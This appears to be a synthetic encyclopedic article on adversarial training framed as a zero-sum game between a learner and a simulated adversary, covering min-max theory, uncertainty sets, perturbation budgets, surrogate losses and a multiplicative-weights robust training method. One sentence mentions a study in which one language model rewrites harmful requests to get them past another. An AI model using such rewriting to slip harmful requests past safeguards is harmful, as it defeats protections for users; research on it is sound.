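# Training robust models by playing a simulated zero-sum game against an adversary

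## Worst-case training as a two-player game

Training against a simulated adversary is a way to make a machine-learning model robust, which means keeping its errors low under conditions that differ from the ones it was built on. One algorithm, the learner, chooses the model to lower its loss, the number that measures how wrong the model is. A second algorithm, the adversary, changes the data, the loss function, the environment or the model's own parameters to raise that number. Throughout training, the learner trains on what the adversary has produced, and the adversary responds to the new model. Researchers have applied the method to image classifiers, simulated robots and language models. Most of its theory comes from the mathematics of two-player games.

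### From average loss to worst-case loss

Ordinary training minimises a model's mean loss over the training examples, but a low mean can hide a serious failure. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a character recogniser that must handle both photographs, where letters appear rotated or on patterned backgrounds, and low-resolution images, where pixel noise is the problem. If one kind of image is rare in the training data, the recogniser can do badly on it and still have a low mean loss.

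The robust version of the problem puts a maximum where the average was. Write x for a model and L₁, …, Lₘ for a list of loss functions, one per condition. The worst-case loss of x is the largest of the m numbers Lᵢ(x), and robust training looks for the model that makes this largest number as small as possible:

min over x of max over i of Lᵢ(x)

The set of things the maximum ranges over is called the uncertainty set. Here it is a short list, but it can be infinite. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) let it contain every small change to every input image. They minimise the loss under the worst permitted change, averaged over images. If this average is close to zero, almost no image has a permitted change that fools the model. The formula gives no information about changes outside the set.

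The formula describes a game in which the learner picks x, the adversary picks i, and the learner loses Lᵢ(x). The adversary gains the same amount, so the game is zero-sum and a single number records the outcome for both. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, write such games as a table with a row for each choice of the learner, a column for each choice of the adversary, and the learner's loss in each cell. Rock-paper-scissors becomes a three-by-three table with 1 for a defeat, 0 for a win and ½ for a tie. A player's best response is the optimal choice against a fixed choice by the other player. For example, paper is the best response to rock.

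### Three models and two losses

Most of what the subject takes from game theory shows up in a table with three models and two losses.

| The learner's choice | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Even mixture of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A and B are each perfect under one condition and useless under the other, while C is mediocre under both. For now, we ignore the last row and assume each player makes one definite choice.

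If the learner commits first, the adversary answers A with loss 2 and B with loss 1, so the learner does best with C and incurs a loss of 0.6. If the adversary commits first, the learner answers loss 1 with A and loss 2 with B, and incurs no loss. Moving second therefore lowers the learner's loss by 0.6 in this table. Moving second never hurts in a zero-sum game, because the second player knows the first player's choice. Robust training deliberately puts the learner in the weaker position of moving first, because the model has to be fixed before the conditions of use arise. Game theorists call a game with this fixed order a Stackelberg game. Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald (2022) point out in *Robust No-Regret Learning in Min-Max Stackelberg Games* that the order still matters, even for well-behaved losses, when the first player's choice limits what the second may do.

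The table also has no resting point when the players are limited to single choices. If the learner starts with C and the adversary with loss 1, the learner would switch to A, the adversary would then switch to loss 2, the learner to B, and the adversary back to loss 1. The learner would then return to A, and the cycle would repeat forever. Larger training games suffer from the same kind of cycling.

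The learner can also choose a mixture, which is a probability distribution over models. It draws one model at random from the mixture to use, and the mixture's loss is the expected loss of that draw. An even mixture of A and B has an expected loss of 0.5 whichever loss the adversary picks, which is better than C, the best single model. Adding some C to the mixture does not help. If C has probability c, the average of the two expected losses is 0.5 + 0.1c, so the larger one is at least 0.5 + 0.1c.

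The adversary may randomise too. If it picks loss 2 with probability q, the learner's expected loss is q for A, 1 − q for B and 0.6 for C. The smaller of q and 1 − q is never above 0.5, so the most the adversary can guarantee itself when it commits first is 0.5, at q = ½. The learner can also hold its expected loss to 0.5 when it commits first, so moving second no longer gives either player an advantage. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this is true of every finite zero-sum game in which both players may randomise. The amount that both players can guarantee, here 0.5, is called the value of the game. The two even mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its own choice alone.

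C is the best single model, but it is never a best response to the adversary, because against every q either A or B has a loss of 0.5 or less. A training procedure that collects best responses will therefore find A and B but never C. A and B work well in a mixture, but either one used alone has a worst-case loss of 1.

The figure of 0.5 also requires the adversary to choose without seeing which model is drawn, though it may know the probabilities. An adversary that sees the draw will pick the loss on which that model fails, so the even mixture has a loss of 1 every time, far worse than C. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (Pokutta and Xu, 2017) calls such an adversary anticipatory and shows that earlier work on robust optimisation had overlooked the difference between the two kinds of adversary. In the paper's counterexample, the learner tries to maximise a guaranteed score. The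 best possible guarantee is 0, but the averaged output of one published method never guarantees more than −1/5. The method of Chen and colleagues avoids this problem because its learner responds to the adversary's whole distribution rather than to a sample from it.

The same arithmetic appears with actual classifiers. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, place inputs on a line. Half carry the label −1 and sit at 0. The other half carry the label +1 and sit at −1 or 1 in equal numbers. The adversary may move any input by up to 1. Each of two simple classifiers errs on a quarter of the untouched inputs, and the adversary can raise either one's error to 100%. Tossing a coin between the two brings the error under attack down to 75%, since the adversary has to push the inputs at 0 to one side or the other and each push fools only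 one of the classifiers. (A classifier that ignored its input and always gave the same answer would err on only half, so the example is about randomising between these two and is no advertisement for either.)

A general theorem extends von Neumann's equality to this kind of game, which has infinitely many possible classifiers and perturbations. If the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition, the game has the same value whichever player moves first, provided the classifier and the attacker can both randomise. An optimal attack always exists, but there may be no optimal mixture of classifiers, only mixtures that come arbitrarily close to the game's value.

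Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that a game between a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attacker has no equilibrium if the attacker is penalised even slightly for altering inputs. Without the penalty, there can be a trivial equilibrium in which the attacker pushes every input towards the decision boundary, including inputs whose classification it cannot change, and the classifier gains nothing by moving the boundary.

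### Repeated play and regret

The table for a neural network would need a row for every possible setting of millions of weights, so nobody can write it out. Training instead repeats the game over many rounds. A player's performance is usually measured by its regret, which is how much more it lost over all rounds than its best fixed choice would have lost. Suppose the adversary in the small table alternates between loss 1 and loss 2 for ten rounds, while the learner starts with B and then plays the best response to the previous round's loss. The adversary switches each time, so the learner loses 1 every round, 10 in all. Model A would have lost 5 if played throughout, so the regret is 5, or 0.5 per round.

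Better rules exist. A player is called no-regret if its average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Freund and Schapire analyse a simple no-regret player that keeps a weight on each row, shrinks the weights of rows that would have done badly, and plays rows in proportion to their weights. With n rows, losses between 0 and 1, and T rounds, its average regret is at most √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T, whatever the opponent does. For three rows and a thousand rounds, this bound is about 0.05.

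They derive von Neumann's theorem from this bound in a few lines. If the row player follows the rule and the column player best-responds in every round, the average of the row player's mixtures has a worst-case loss that exceeds the game's value by at most the regret bound. The proof therefore also provides a training method, which Chen and colleagues use with the roles exchanged, so that their adversary does the reweighting and their learner best-responds. The proof covers the average of all the rounds but not the last round alone, which matters because ordinary machine learning keeps only the last model.

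### Non-convex loss

A loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, if the loss at the midpoint between two models is never above the average of their losses. In a convex problem, the mixture in the table would be unnecessary, because averaging the parameters of A and B would give a single model with a loss of at most 0.5 in both columns. C would then no longer be the best single choice. The gap between 0.6 and 0.5 can exist only because no such midpoint model is available.

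Neural networks have non-convex losses, with many separate valleys, and the point halfway between two good networks may be a bad one. As a result, the order of play may matter when the learner must choose a single model. The learner also can't be sure of finding a best response, because gradient descent may stop in a valley that isn't the lowest. Chen and colleagues say they have no guarantee for neural-network training. They instead assume a training oracle, a procedure that returns a model whose average loss on a given mixture of losses is within a factor α of the lowest possible. Their results hold to the extent that real training behaves like the oracle. The adversary can have the same problem. In the game of Mądry and colleagues, it searches for the worst change to an image, but the loss has many separate peaks, and gradient steps may stop at one that isn't the highest.

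### What "simulated" means

The adversary is code inside the training loop, not a real attacker, so Pokutta and Xu call the procedure imaginary play. Whoever sets up the training decides what the adversary may change, by how much, and how hard it searches.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) shows how much freedom a designer has in choosing the adversary's powers. In the paper, simulated robots learned to walk, hop and swim while a second program, the adversary, pushed on their feet or bodies. The pushes stood in for possible errors in the simulator, such as the wrong friction or limb weight. Because the adversary exists only in simulation, the designer can also give it powers the robot lacks, such as changing the ground's friction mid-run. The designer also limits the adversary's force. If the limit is zero, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement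 learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. If the limit is too high, learning becomes unstable, and in the extreme the robot can never do its task and has nothing to learn from. The adversary learns too, because a robot trained against a fixed one can learn to counter that one pattern of pushes and little else.

An adversary with too much power also hurts performance outside robotics. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) deals with classifiers whose opponents alter data to avoid detection. Earlier models of this game let the adversary alter data without restriction, and classifiers trained this way performed worse. The paper adds a constraint that keeps the altered data similar to the original.

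The payoff is also a design choice. Classifiers are usually judged by their number of errors, but this number changes in whole steps, so it gives gradient methods no useful gradient. In practice, both players optimize a smooth substitute. Robey (2025) argues in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that doing well on the substitute does not guarantee doing well on the error count, and that the two players should pursue different objectives, which would make the game no longer zero-sum.

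### How the method developed

Von Neumann's theorem established that a solution exists but gave no practical way to compute one. *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (Brown, 1949), a RAND Corporation memorandum, proposed several processes that converge to a solution. In one of them, which became known as fictitious play, each player in every round plays the best response to all of the opponent's past moves. *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) proved that the resulting averages approach the value of the game for any finite zero-sum game. On the three-model table, the learner would play only A and B, and the averages would approach 0.5.

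*Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2007) reports that Brown had the players update in turn, whereas nearly all the later literature has them update together. Robinson's proof covers both versions, but only for zero-sum games. Lloyd Shapley later found a three-by-three non-zero-sum game in which the process never settles. Updating in turn is still used in machine learning. Pinto and colleagues, for example, train the robot for a while with the adversary frozen, then the adversary with the robot frozen.

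The link to machine learning came through boosting, a technique that combines many weak classifiers, each only slightly better than guessing, into a strong one. Freund and Schapire interpreted boosting as a game played on a table of classifiers against training examples, with a 1 wherever a classifier gets an example wrong. Suppose that for every weighting of the examples, some classifier has an error of at most ½ − γ, for a fixed positive γ. Von Neumann's theorem then guarantees a single weighting of the classifiers under which those that misclassify any given example hold less than half the total weight, so a weighted majority vote gets every example right. The boosting algorithm finds such a vote by playing the game. A simulated adversary keeps raising the relative weight of the examples that the latest classifier got wrong, and a learner keeps training a new classifier on the reweighted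 data. This preceded the deep-learning versions of 2017 by some twenty years. *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* later interpreted a wider family of reweighting methods as the same game.

Before 2017, researchers were already training deep networks against simple simulated adversaries by adding images altered with a single gradient step to the training data. Mądry and colleagues interpreted this practice as a simplified form of the min-max problem, and they trace their own formulation of that problem to the statistician Abraham Wald. Three 2017 papers gave the adversary a larger role: Pinto and colleagues placed it in a physics simulator, Mądry and colleagues had it perturb images by repeated gradient steps, and Chen and colleagues had it reweight a list of corruptions. Recent papers keep the two-player game, though the players can be quite different. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement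 Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still starts from a zero-sum game of the kind Pinto and colleagues used, while in *MAGIC* (2026) both players are language models, one of which rewrites harmful requests to get them past the other.

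## Choosing what the adversary may change and what it is paid for

Before training starts, the designer has to choose the uncertainty set and the adversary's payoff. Better optimisation can't make up for a set that omits the conditions the model will meet.

### Six kinds of uncertainty set

| Uncertainty set | What it represents | The adversary's problem | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite list of corruptions or groups | Known conditions, such as noisy images | Compare a few average losses | Any condition not on the list |
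| Norm ball around each input | Small changes to single inputs | A non-concave search for every input | Larger changes, and small changes of other kinds |
| Ball of distributions around the data | A different population of inputs | Easy if it only reweights examples, hard if it moves them | Populations beyond the radius |
| The model's weights | Imprecise or altered weights | One non-concave search over all the weights | Changes tailored to one input |
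| A simulator's settings | Unknown physical conditions | Often trial and error | Physics that the simulator lacks |
| A second trained model | An opponent that adapts | A full training problem | Attacks that this opponent never learns |

When the adversary chooses from a list of corruptions, as in the character recogniser of Chen and colleagues, it picks one weighting for the whole dataset. A norm-ball adversary picks a separate change for every image, usually within the ℓ∞ ball, which lets each pixel change by at most a fixed amount ε. Finding these separate changes takes a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with the common ten-step search takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

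A norm ball also uses only one measure of how small a change is. An image rotated by a few degrees looks almost the same to a person, but many of its pixels may have changed by far more than ε. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a simple statistical setting, a model must give up some robustness to one kind of perturbation to gain robustness to another. They found similar trade-offs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Training against one kind of perturbation doesn't guarantee robustness to others and sometimes makes a model more vulnerable to them.

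When the adversary can choose any distribution within a ball, its freedom depends on how the designer measures distance. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes two standard families of distance, one of which is the φ-divergences. A φ-divergence compares the probability of each input before and after the change. In the χ² version, the distance is the average over the original data of (t − 1)², where t is the new probability divided by the old. Suppose 90% of the training images are photographs and 10% are low-resolution scans. Doubling the share of scans gives a distance of 0.11, while making the two kinds equally common gives 1.78. A designer who sets the radius at 0.5 therefore rules out equal shares, perhaps without meaning to. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) points out that the adversary also can't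 give weight to inputs that originally had zero probability. On a fixed training set, it can therefore only reweight existing examples.

The other family, Wasserstein distances, measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so the adversary can create new inputs. The simplest version limits the average distance moved. With 100 images and an average of 0.01, the adversary could move one image by 1 and leave the rest unchanged. The strictest version limits the largest distance moved, which is equivalent to a norm ball around each input. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, uses this link to analyse adversarial training as a game over distributions. This family is the harder one to use with deep networks. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* notes that several exact methods assume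 a convex objective, and that replacing the problem with a search for damaging inputs can be too conservative.

A change to the weights affects the model's output on every input. Designers often combine such changes with a norm ball on the input. For example, *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) combines a radius of 0.005 for the weights with an ε of 8/255 for the pixels. In the last two rows of the table, the adversary may have to learn, like the program that pushed the robots of Pinto and colleagues or the attacking language model in *MAGIC*. It may then explore only a small part of the set of allowed changes.

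### Setting the budget

The budget is the size of the set of allowed changes, such as ε for a norm ball or the force limit for an adversary that pushes a robot. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so an ε of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range.

In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with four budgets and attacked each model at 8/255.

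| Training budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.1% | 21.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.7% | 37.6% |
| 8/255 | 78.4% | 48.9% |
| 16/255 | 68.4% | 48.7% |

Training below the test budget left the model vulnerable to attack. Training at twice the test budget lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points and did not improve accuracy under attack.

The adversary in these runs took 16 gradient steps per image. With four steps, training at 16/255 gave only 21.5% accuracy under attack, against 34.2% for training at 8/255, so training with a larger ball requires a more thorough search. A search that uses little compute can also fail abruptly. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *SORA* (2026), which compares fast training methods, MultiGrad's accuracy under attack fell from 36.7% after training at 12/255 to 0% after training at 16/255.

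A model may not be robust to changes much larger than those it was trained against. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier with an ε of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy fell sharply just beyond 0.3. With an ε above 0.5, an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label. The network also needs enough capacity for the ε used in training. Small networks that could learn to classify unaltered digits gave the same answer for every image when Mądry and colleagues trained them against a strong adversary.

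An attack may change what an image shows well before it turns the image grey. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and estimated from a small study with human judges that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. The model scored 74% under this attack, so most of its errors were still on images that people could label. But a model that gave the original labels for that 10% would be giving answers that people consider wrong.

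The customary budget of 8/255 is therefore a convention for one kind of image. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 and reports that robust models trained at 8/255 had slightly lower test accuracy. The budget can also vary between examples. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) scores each image by how much of its adversarial change runs along the surface formed by natural data, then gives the higher-scoring half the full budget and the other half none. When the budget is the radius of a ball of distributions, *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that values derived from theory can be conservative, and lists alternatives that include resampling the data and choosing the radius on a validation set.

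### The objection to a shared surrogate

Researchers call a smooth substitute for the number of errors a surrogate. The most common is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. Mądry and colleagues used it for both players in 2017, and *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) still defines adversarial training that way.

The objection in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* comes from an earlier paper by Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. The argument has four steps:

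1. The aim is a model that makes few errors under the worst permitted changes.
2. The learner can safely minimise an upper bound on its errors. With base-2 logarithms, cross-entropy is at least 1 on every misclassified input, so an average of 0.1 means that at most 10% of the inputs are misclassified.
3. The adversary maximises the same upper bound. Raising an upper bound need not raise the quantity beneath it, so the change with the highest cross-entropy may cause no error, even if another permitted change would.
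4. The learner then trains on harmless changes, which need not make it robust to harmful ones.

The paper's appendix gives an example with three classes. A classifier receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, computes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ for classes 1, 2 and 3, and picks the class with the highest score. The input (0, −1) belongs to class 1, and the adversary may move it by up to 0.8 in any direction. The cross-entropy uses natural logarithms.

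| Move | Scores | Probability of class 1 | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | Class 1, correct |
| Raise x₂ by 0.8 | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.38 | 0.97 | Class 1, correct |
| Raise x₁ and x₂ by 0.57 each | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.92 | Class 3, wrong |

Raising x₂ by 0.8 gives the highest cross-entropy of any permitted move, so an adversary that maximizes cross-entropy exactly will choose it and miss the error. Cross-entropy depends on the total probability of the wrong classes, whereas an error requires only one of them to overtake the correct class. This mismatch can be larger when there are more classes. With ten nearly equal probabilities and the correct class just ahead, cross-entropy is about 2.3 and the answer is right. If one wrong class narrowly beats the correct one and the two share all the probability, cross-entropy is only about 0.7, but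 the answer is wrong.

With two classes, a perfect adversary can't make this mistake, because cross-entropy rises whenever the wrong class gains on the right one. A gradient search may still fail, however. Mianjy and Arora trained an ordinary network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. An attack that maximised cross-entropy caused errors on 0.3% of the test images. With the same budget, an attack that maximised a "reflected" version of the loss caused errors on 25.6%. Both payoffs rank the possible changes the same way here, so the difference must come from the search. Where the network is confidently right, cross-entropy is almost flat but the reflected loss is steep.

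### How much of the guarantee is lost

The worst-case surrogate loss is an upper bound on the worst-case error, so a value close to zero still guarantees robustness. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the surrogate voids all guarantees of robustness. The guarantee fails when the search misses the maximum or when the maximum is not small. The second condition alone rules out a useful guarantee for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which classified only 45.8% of images correctly under their strongest attack. When the bound is this loose, lowering the surrogate loss further does not necessarily lower the error.

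Even when the adversary is perfect, minimising the surrogate may not lead to the right model. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no surrogate that is convex in the model's score, as cross-entropy is, can ensure the right model for all data. Frank gives an example in which two classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time. Another classifier answers +1 with a tiny score everywhere except at the exact centre, where it answers −1. The adversary can move every input of class +1 to the centre and keep every input of class −1 off it, so this classifier is always wrong. Yet as its scores shrink towards zero, its worst-case surrogate loss approaches the lowest possible value.

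Real data rarely look like this, and Frank calls such failures "rather atypical". For two classes and data spread smoothly over the input space, a convex surrogate leads to the lowest worst-case error if the best robust classifier is essentially unique. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) also defends convex losses, provided the designer chooses an appropriate score threshold between the classes.

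### Giving the players different objectives

Robey and colleagues keep cross-entropy as the learner's loss but have the adversary maximise the margin, which is the highest wrong score minus the correct score. The margin is positive exactly when the model is wrong, so maximising it finds an error if the set of allowed changes contains one. In the three-class example, the margin is −0.20 after the move that maximises cross-entropy and +0.13 after the move that causes the error.

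Their attack, BETA, runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin. Searching only for the most likely wrong class would take less computation, but it can miss errors. Mianjy and Arora give an example with scores of 2, 1 and 0 in which no permitted change lets the second class overtake the first, yet the third class's score can reach 3. The full search takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and would take 999 on a problem with a thousand classes.

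BETA was nearly as strong an attack as AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models and ran about five times as fast. It left their accuracies 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did. An existing attack, APGD-T, came at least as close to AutoAttack on all nine models with the same number of steps as BETA.

BETA's clearest benefit in training was to reduce robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks and then falls as training continues. Under a ten-step cross-entropy attack, the accuracy of a network trained in the standard way with ten-step attacks fell from 46.7% at its best checkpoint to 39.9% at its last. With ten-step BETA training, accuracy fell from 45.7% to 45.4%. But a designer who keeps the best checkpoint gains little from BETA. Under APGD, a stronger attack, the best checkpoints scored 44.4% with standard training and 44.3% with BETA, and BETA training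 required much more computation.

Separate objectives also make sense when the real opponent has its own aims. A spammer gains when spam gets through but not when the filter blocks ordinary mail. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) models this kind of opponent with a loss function of its own.

### The case for keeping the game zero-sum

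With a shared payoff, there is one objective to analyse, and its value tracks the progress of training. The learner's update is also simpler. Under suitable smoothness conditions, Danskin's theorem lets the learner treat the worst perturbation as fixed and step down the gradient of the loss there, because small changes in that perturbation don't affect the maximum to first order. Neural networks don't meet these conditions exactly, but Mądry and colleagues saw the worst-case loss fall steadily when they trained this way. If the adversary maximises something else, these changes matter, so an exact gradient must include how the perturbation changes with the weights. The training algorithm of Robey and colleagues omits this term.

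The practical evidence also favours the simple form, in which both players share one surrogate loss. On CIFAR-10, Mianjy and Arora found no significant difference between training against an adversary that maximised cross-entropy and one that maximised the reflected loss. At 8/255 with 16 steps, the two models scored 48.9% and 48.8% under attack. From their digit experiments, they concluded that adversarial training can succeed without a strong attack. The 74% model of Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES, which adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for changing the prediction under perturbation. The adversary maximises only the penalty, but the ordinary loss doesn't depend on the perturbation, so the adversary also maximises the sum that the model minimises. That model had far more data and computation than the networks in Robey and colleagues' training comparison, so the scores don't show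 which payoff is better, but they do show that a shared surrogate is compatible with leading results. It is a reasonable default for most classifiers, with a margin-based attack used for testing.

### Questions to settle before training

- Which differences between training and use are likely, and does the set contain them?
- Does every permitted change leave the correct answer the same? People can check a sample of attacked inputs at the chosen budget.
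- Can the network learn anything at this budget? If it gives one answer to everything, it needs more capacity or a smaller budget.
- Is the search good enough for the size of the set? If doubling the number of steps raises the loss a lot, it isn't.
- Does a high payoff for the adversary actually mean errors? Comparing cross-entropy with the margin on the same model will show how often the two disagree.
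- Which attack will decide which checkpoint to keep, and which attacks will stay out of training for the final test?

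## Best-responding to an adversary that reweights a list of losses

When the uncertainty set is a finite list of losses, the adversary only has to choose a weight for each loss, which requires no hard search. The learner then trains on the weighted mixture as it would on any other data. Chen and colleagues turned this into a training method with a guarantee. It relies on the training oracle from the first section, whose models come within a factor α of the lowest possible weighted loss. An α of 1 means perfect training, and an α of 1.2 allows a loss up to 20% above the minimum. Chen and colleagues call this procedure a Bayesian oracle in the preprint and a stochastic oracle in the published paper, with the same definition.

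### The algorithm

Suppose there are m losses, each with values between 0 and 1. The designer chooses a number of rounds T and a step size η. In each round:

1. The adversary adds up each loss over all the models trained so far.
2. It gives loss i a weight proportional to exp(η × the total for loss i), scaled so that the weights sum to 1.
3. The oracle trains a new model on the losses with these weights.

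The output is the uniform mixture of all T models. The weighting rule, multiplicative weights, exponentially increases the weight of losses on which past models did badly, so the next training run concentrates on them.

Chen and colleagues' recommended step size is about 0.059 for the three-model table from the first section, with a perfect oracle and T = 100. The first rounds go as follows.

| Round | Weights on losses 1 and 2 | Expected loss of A | Expected loss of B | Expected loss of C | Oracle returns |
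|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.6 | A (tied with B) |
| 2 | 0.485, 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.485 | 0.6 | B |
| 3 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.6 | A (tied with B) |

After one round of A and one of B, both totals are equal again, so the learner keeps alternating. It never picks C, because C is not a best response to any weights. After any even number of rounds, the output is an equal mixture of A and B, whose worst-case expected loss of 0.5 is the value of the game.

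### The guarantee and its proof

Write τ for the worst-case loss of the best single model, which is 0.6 in the table. The theorem bounds the worst-case expected loss of the output mixture:

worst-case expected loss ≤ ατ + √(2 ln m / T)

The proof compares the learner's models with the best single model, x*.

1. On every loss in the list, x* has a loss of at most τ. Its weighted average loss is therefore at most τ, whatever the weights.
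2. In each round, the oracle's model has a weighted average loss of at most α times the lowest possible. The lowest possible is no higher than the figure for x*, so the oracle's model has a weighted average loss of at most ατ.
3. Let A be the average of these weighted losses over all T rounds. Since each is at most ατ, so is A.
4. The adversary earned A per round. If its average regret is at most ε, no single loss in the list would have earned it more than A + ε per round.
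5. What loss i would have earned per round is the average of Lᵢ over the T models, which is also the expected Lᵢ of the uniform mixture. The largest of these averages is the mixture's worst-case expected loss, so this is at most ατ + ε.

It remains to bound ε. Let Z be the sum over the list of exp(η × total for loss i). All the totals start at zero, so Z starts at m. In a round where the weighted average loss is a, Z grows by a factor of at most exp(ηa + η²/8). This follows from Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1. After T rounds, Z is at most m × exp(ηTA + η²T/8). But Z is also at least exp(η × the largest total), since that is one of its terms. Taking logarithms and dividing by ηT gives

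largest total / T ≤ A + ln m / (ηT) + η/8

so ε is at most ln m / (ηT) + η/8. With η = √(2 ln m / T), this is about 0.63 times the error term in the theorem. Chen and colleagues use half that step, for which the derivation gives 1.06 times the error term. The best step is four times theirs, and it cuts the error term in half.

The same chain proves a stronger bound if the best mixture of models replaces x* in the first two steps. Under any weights, this mixture's expected loss is at most v, the value of the game. Some single model in the mixture does at least as well as the mixture's average, so the lowest possible weighted loss is also at most v. The bound becomes αv + √(2 ln m / T), where v is at most τ because a single model is a special case of a mixture.

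In the table, v is 0.5 and τ is 0.6. With a perfect oracle, the bound does not fall below C's loss of 0.6 until T = 139, although the actual run reached 0.5 after two rounds. An imperfect oracle can remove the advantage entirely. If α is 1.2, the oracle may return C in the first round, because C's loss of 0.6 is 1.2 times the minimum of 0.5. C adds the same amount to both totals, so the weights stay equal and the oracle may return C in every later round. The output then has a worst-case loss of 0.6, which equals αv.

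### What the guarantee costs

Each round is a full training run. With m = 4 losses, the error term √(2 ln m / T) is about 0.24 after T = 50 rounds, and lowering it to 0.05 takes about 1,110. The length of the list matters much less, because the number of rounds needed grows only with its logarithm. A list of 1,000 losses is 250 times as long but needs only about five times as many rounds, roughly 5,530, to reach the same error term.

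With the best step size, four losses need 278 runs instead of 1,110. The bound is also looser than necessary when some model does well on the whole list. For that case, Chen and colleagues prove a second bound of α(1 + η)τ + ln m / (ηT). If τ is 0.05, the oracle is perfect and η is 0.5, then 111 runs bring the bound down to 0.10, which is 0.05 above τ. Even so, a hundred training runs are impractical for a model that takes weeks to train, and the user also has to store the whole mixture.

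### The digit experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with four sets of corruptions. Each set contained the original images and three altered versions:

- **Background:** a light grey tint, a gradient or a checkerboard behind the digit.
- **Shrink:** the digit shrunk by 25% horizontally, vertically or both ways.
- **Pixel:** three ranges of random changes to the brightness of each pixel.
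- **Mixed:** one corruption from each of the other sets.

The oracle was ordinary training of a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, for 500 steps on batches of 100 images. Each run was slightly less than one pass through the 55,000 training images. The paper applies the weights in two ways. The Hybrid Method gives each training image a single corruption, drawn at random according to the weights. The Composite Method trains the network on all four versions of each image and weights their losses.

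There were three baselines. The first trained every network on the same single corruption. The second, called Even Split, trained each network on one corruption and rotated through the four. The third used the Hybrid Method with no adversary and equal weights. The table gives the worst-case cross-entropy at T = 50, averaged over ten runs. Every row but the last gives the average loss of the 50 networks. The last row gives the loss of an ensemble that averages the networks' predicted probabilities.

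| Method | Background | Shrink | Pixel | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single corruption | 8.85 | 7.19 | 1.82 | 8.75 |
| Even Split | 28.35 | 11.54 | 1.93 | 9.92 |
| Equal weights | 2.06 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Hybrid Method | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| Composite Method | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Composite Method, ensemble | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

Comparing the Hybrid Method with equal weights is the cleanest test of the adversary, because only the weights differ. The adversary lowered the loss by a third on the Background set but by less than 1% on the Pixel set. The Composite Method did better everywhere, but the paper has no equal-weights version of it, so part of its lead may come from showing the network every version of each image. Even Split did badly because each network in it is a specialist. A mixture of specialists is a good choice in the three-model table,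 where the loss from a failure is at most 1. Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so a network that is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar corruption can have an enormous loss.

This also explains the large gap between the ensemble and the separate networks. Suppose one network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.0001. Their separate losses average 4.6, but their average probability is about 0.5, which has a loss of only 0.7. When the loss is convex in the prediction, as cross-entropy is, the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the separate losses, so the guarantee also holds for the ensemble. The paper gives ensemble losses only for the Composite Method, so we can tell how much averaging helps, but not how much of the ensemble's quality is due to the adversary.

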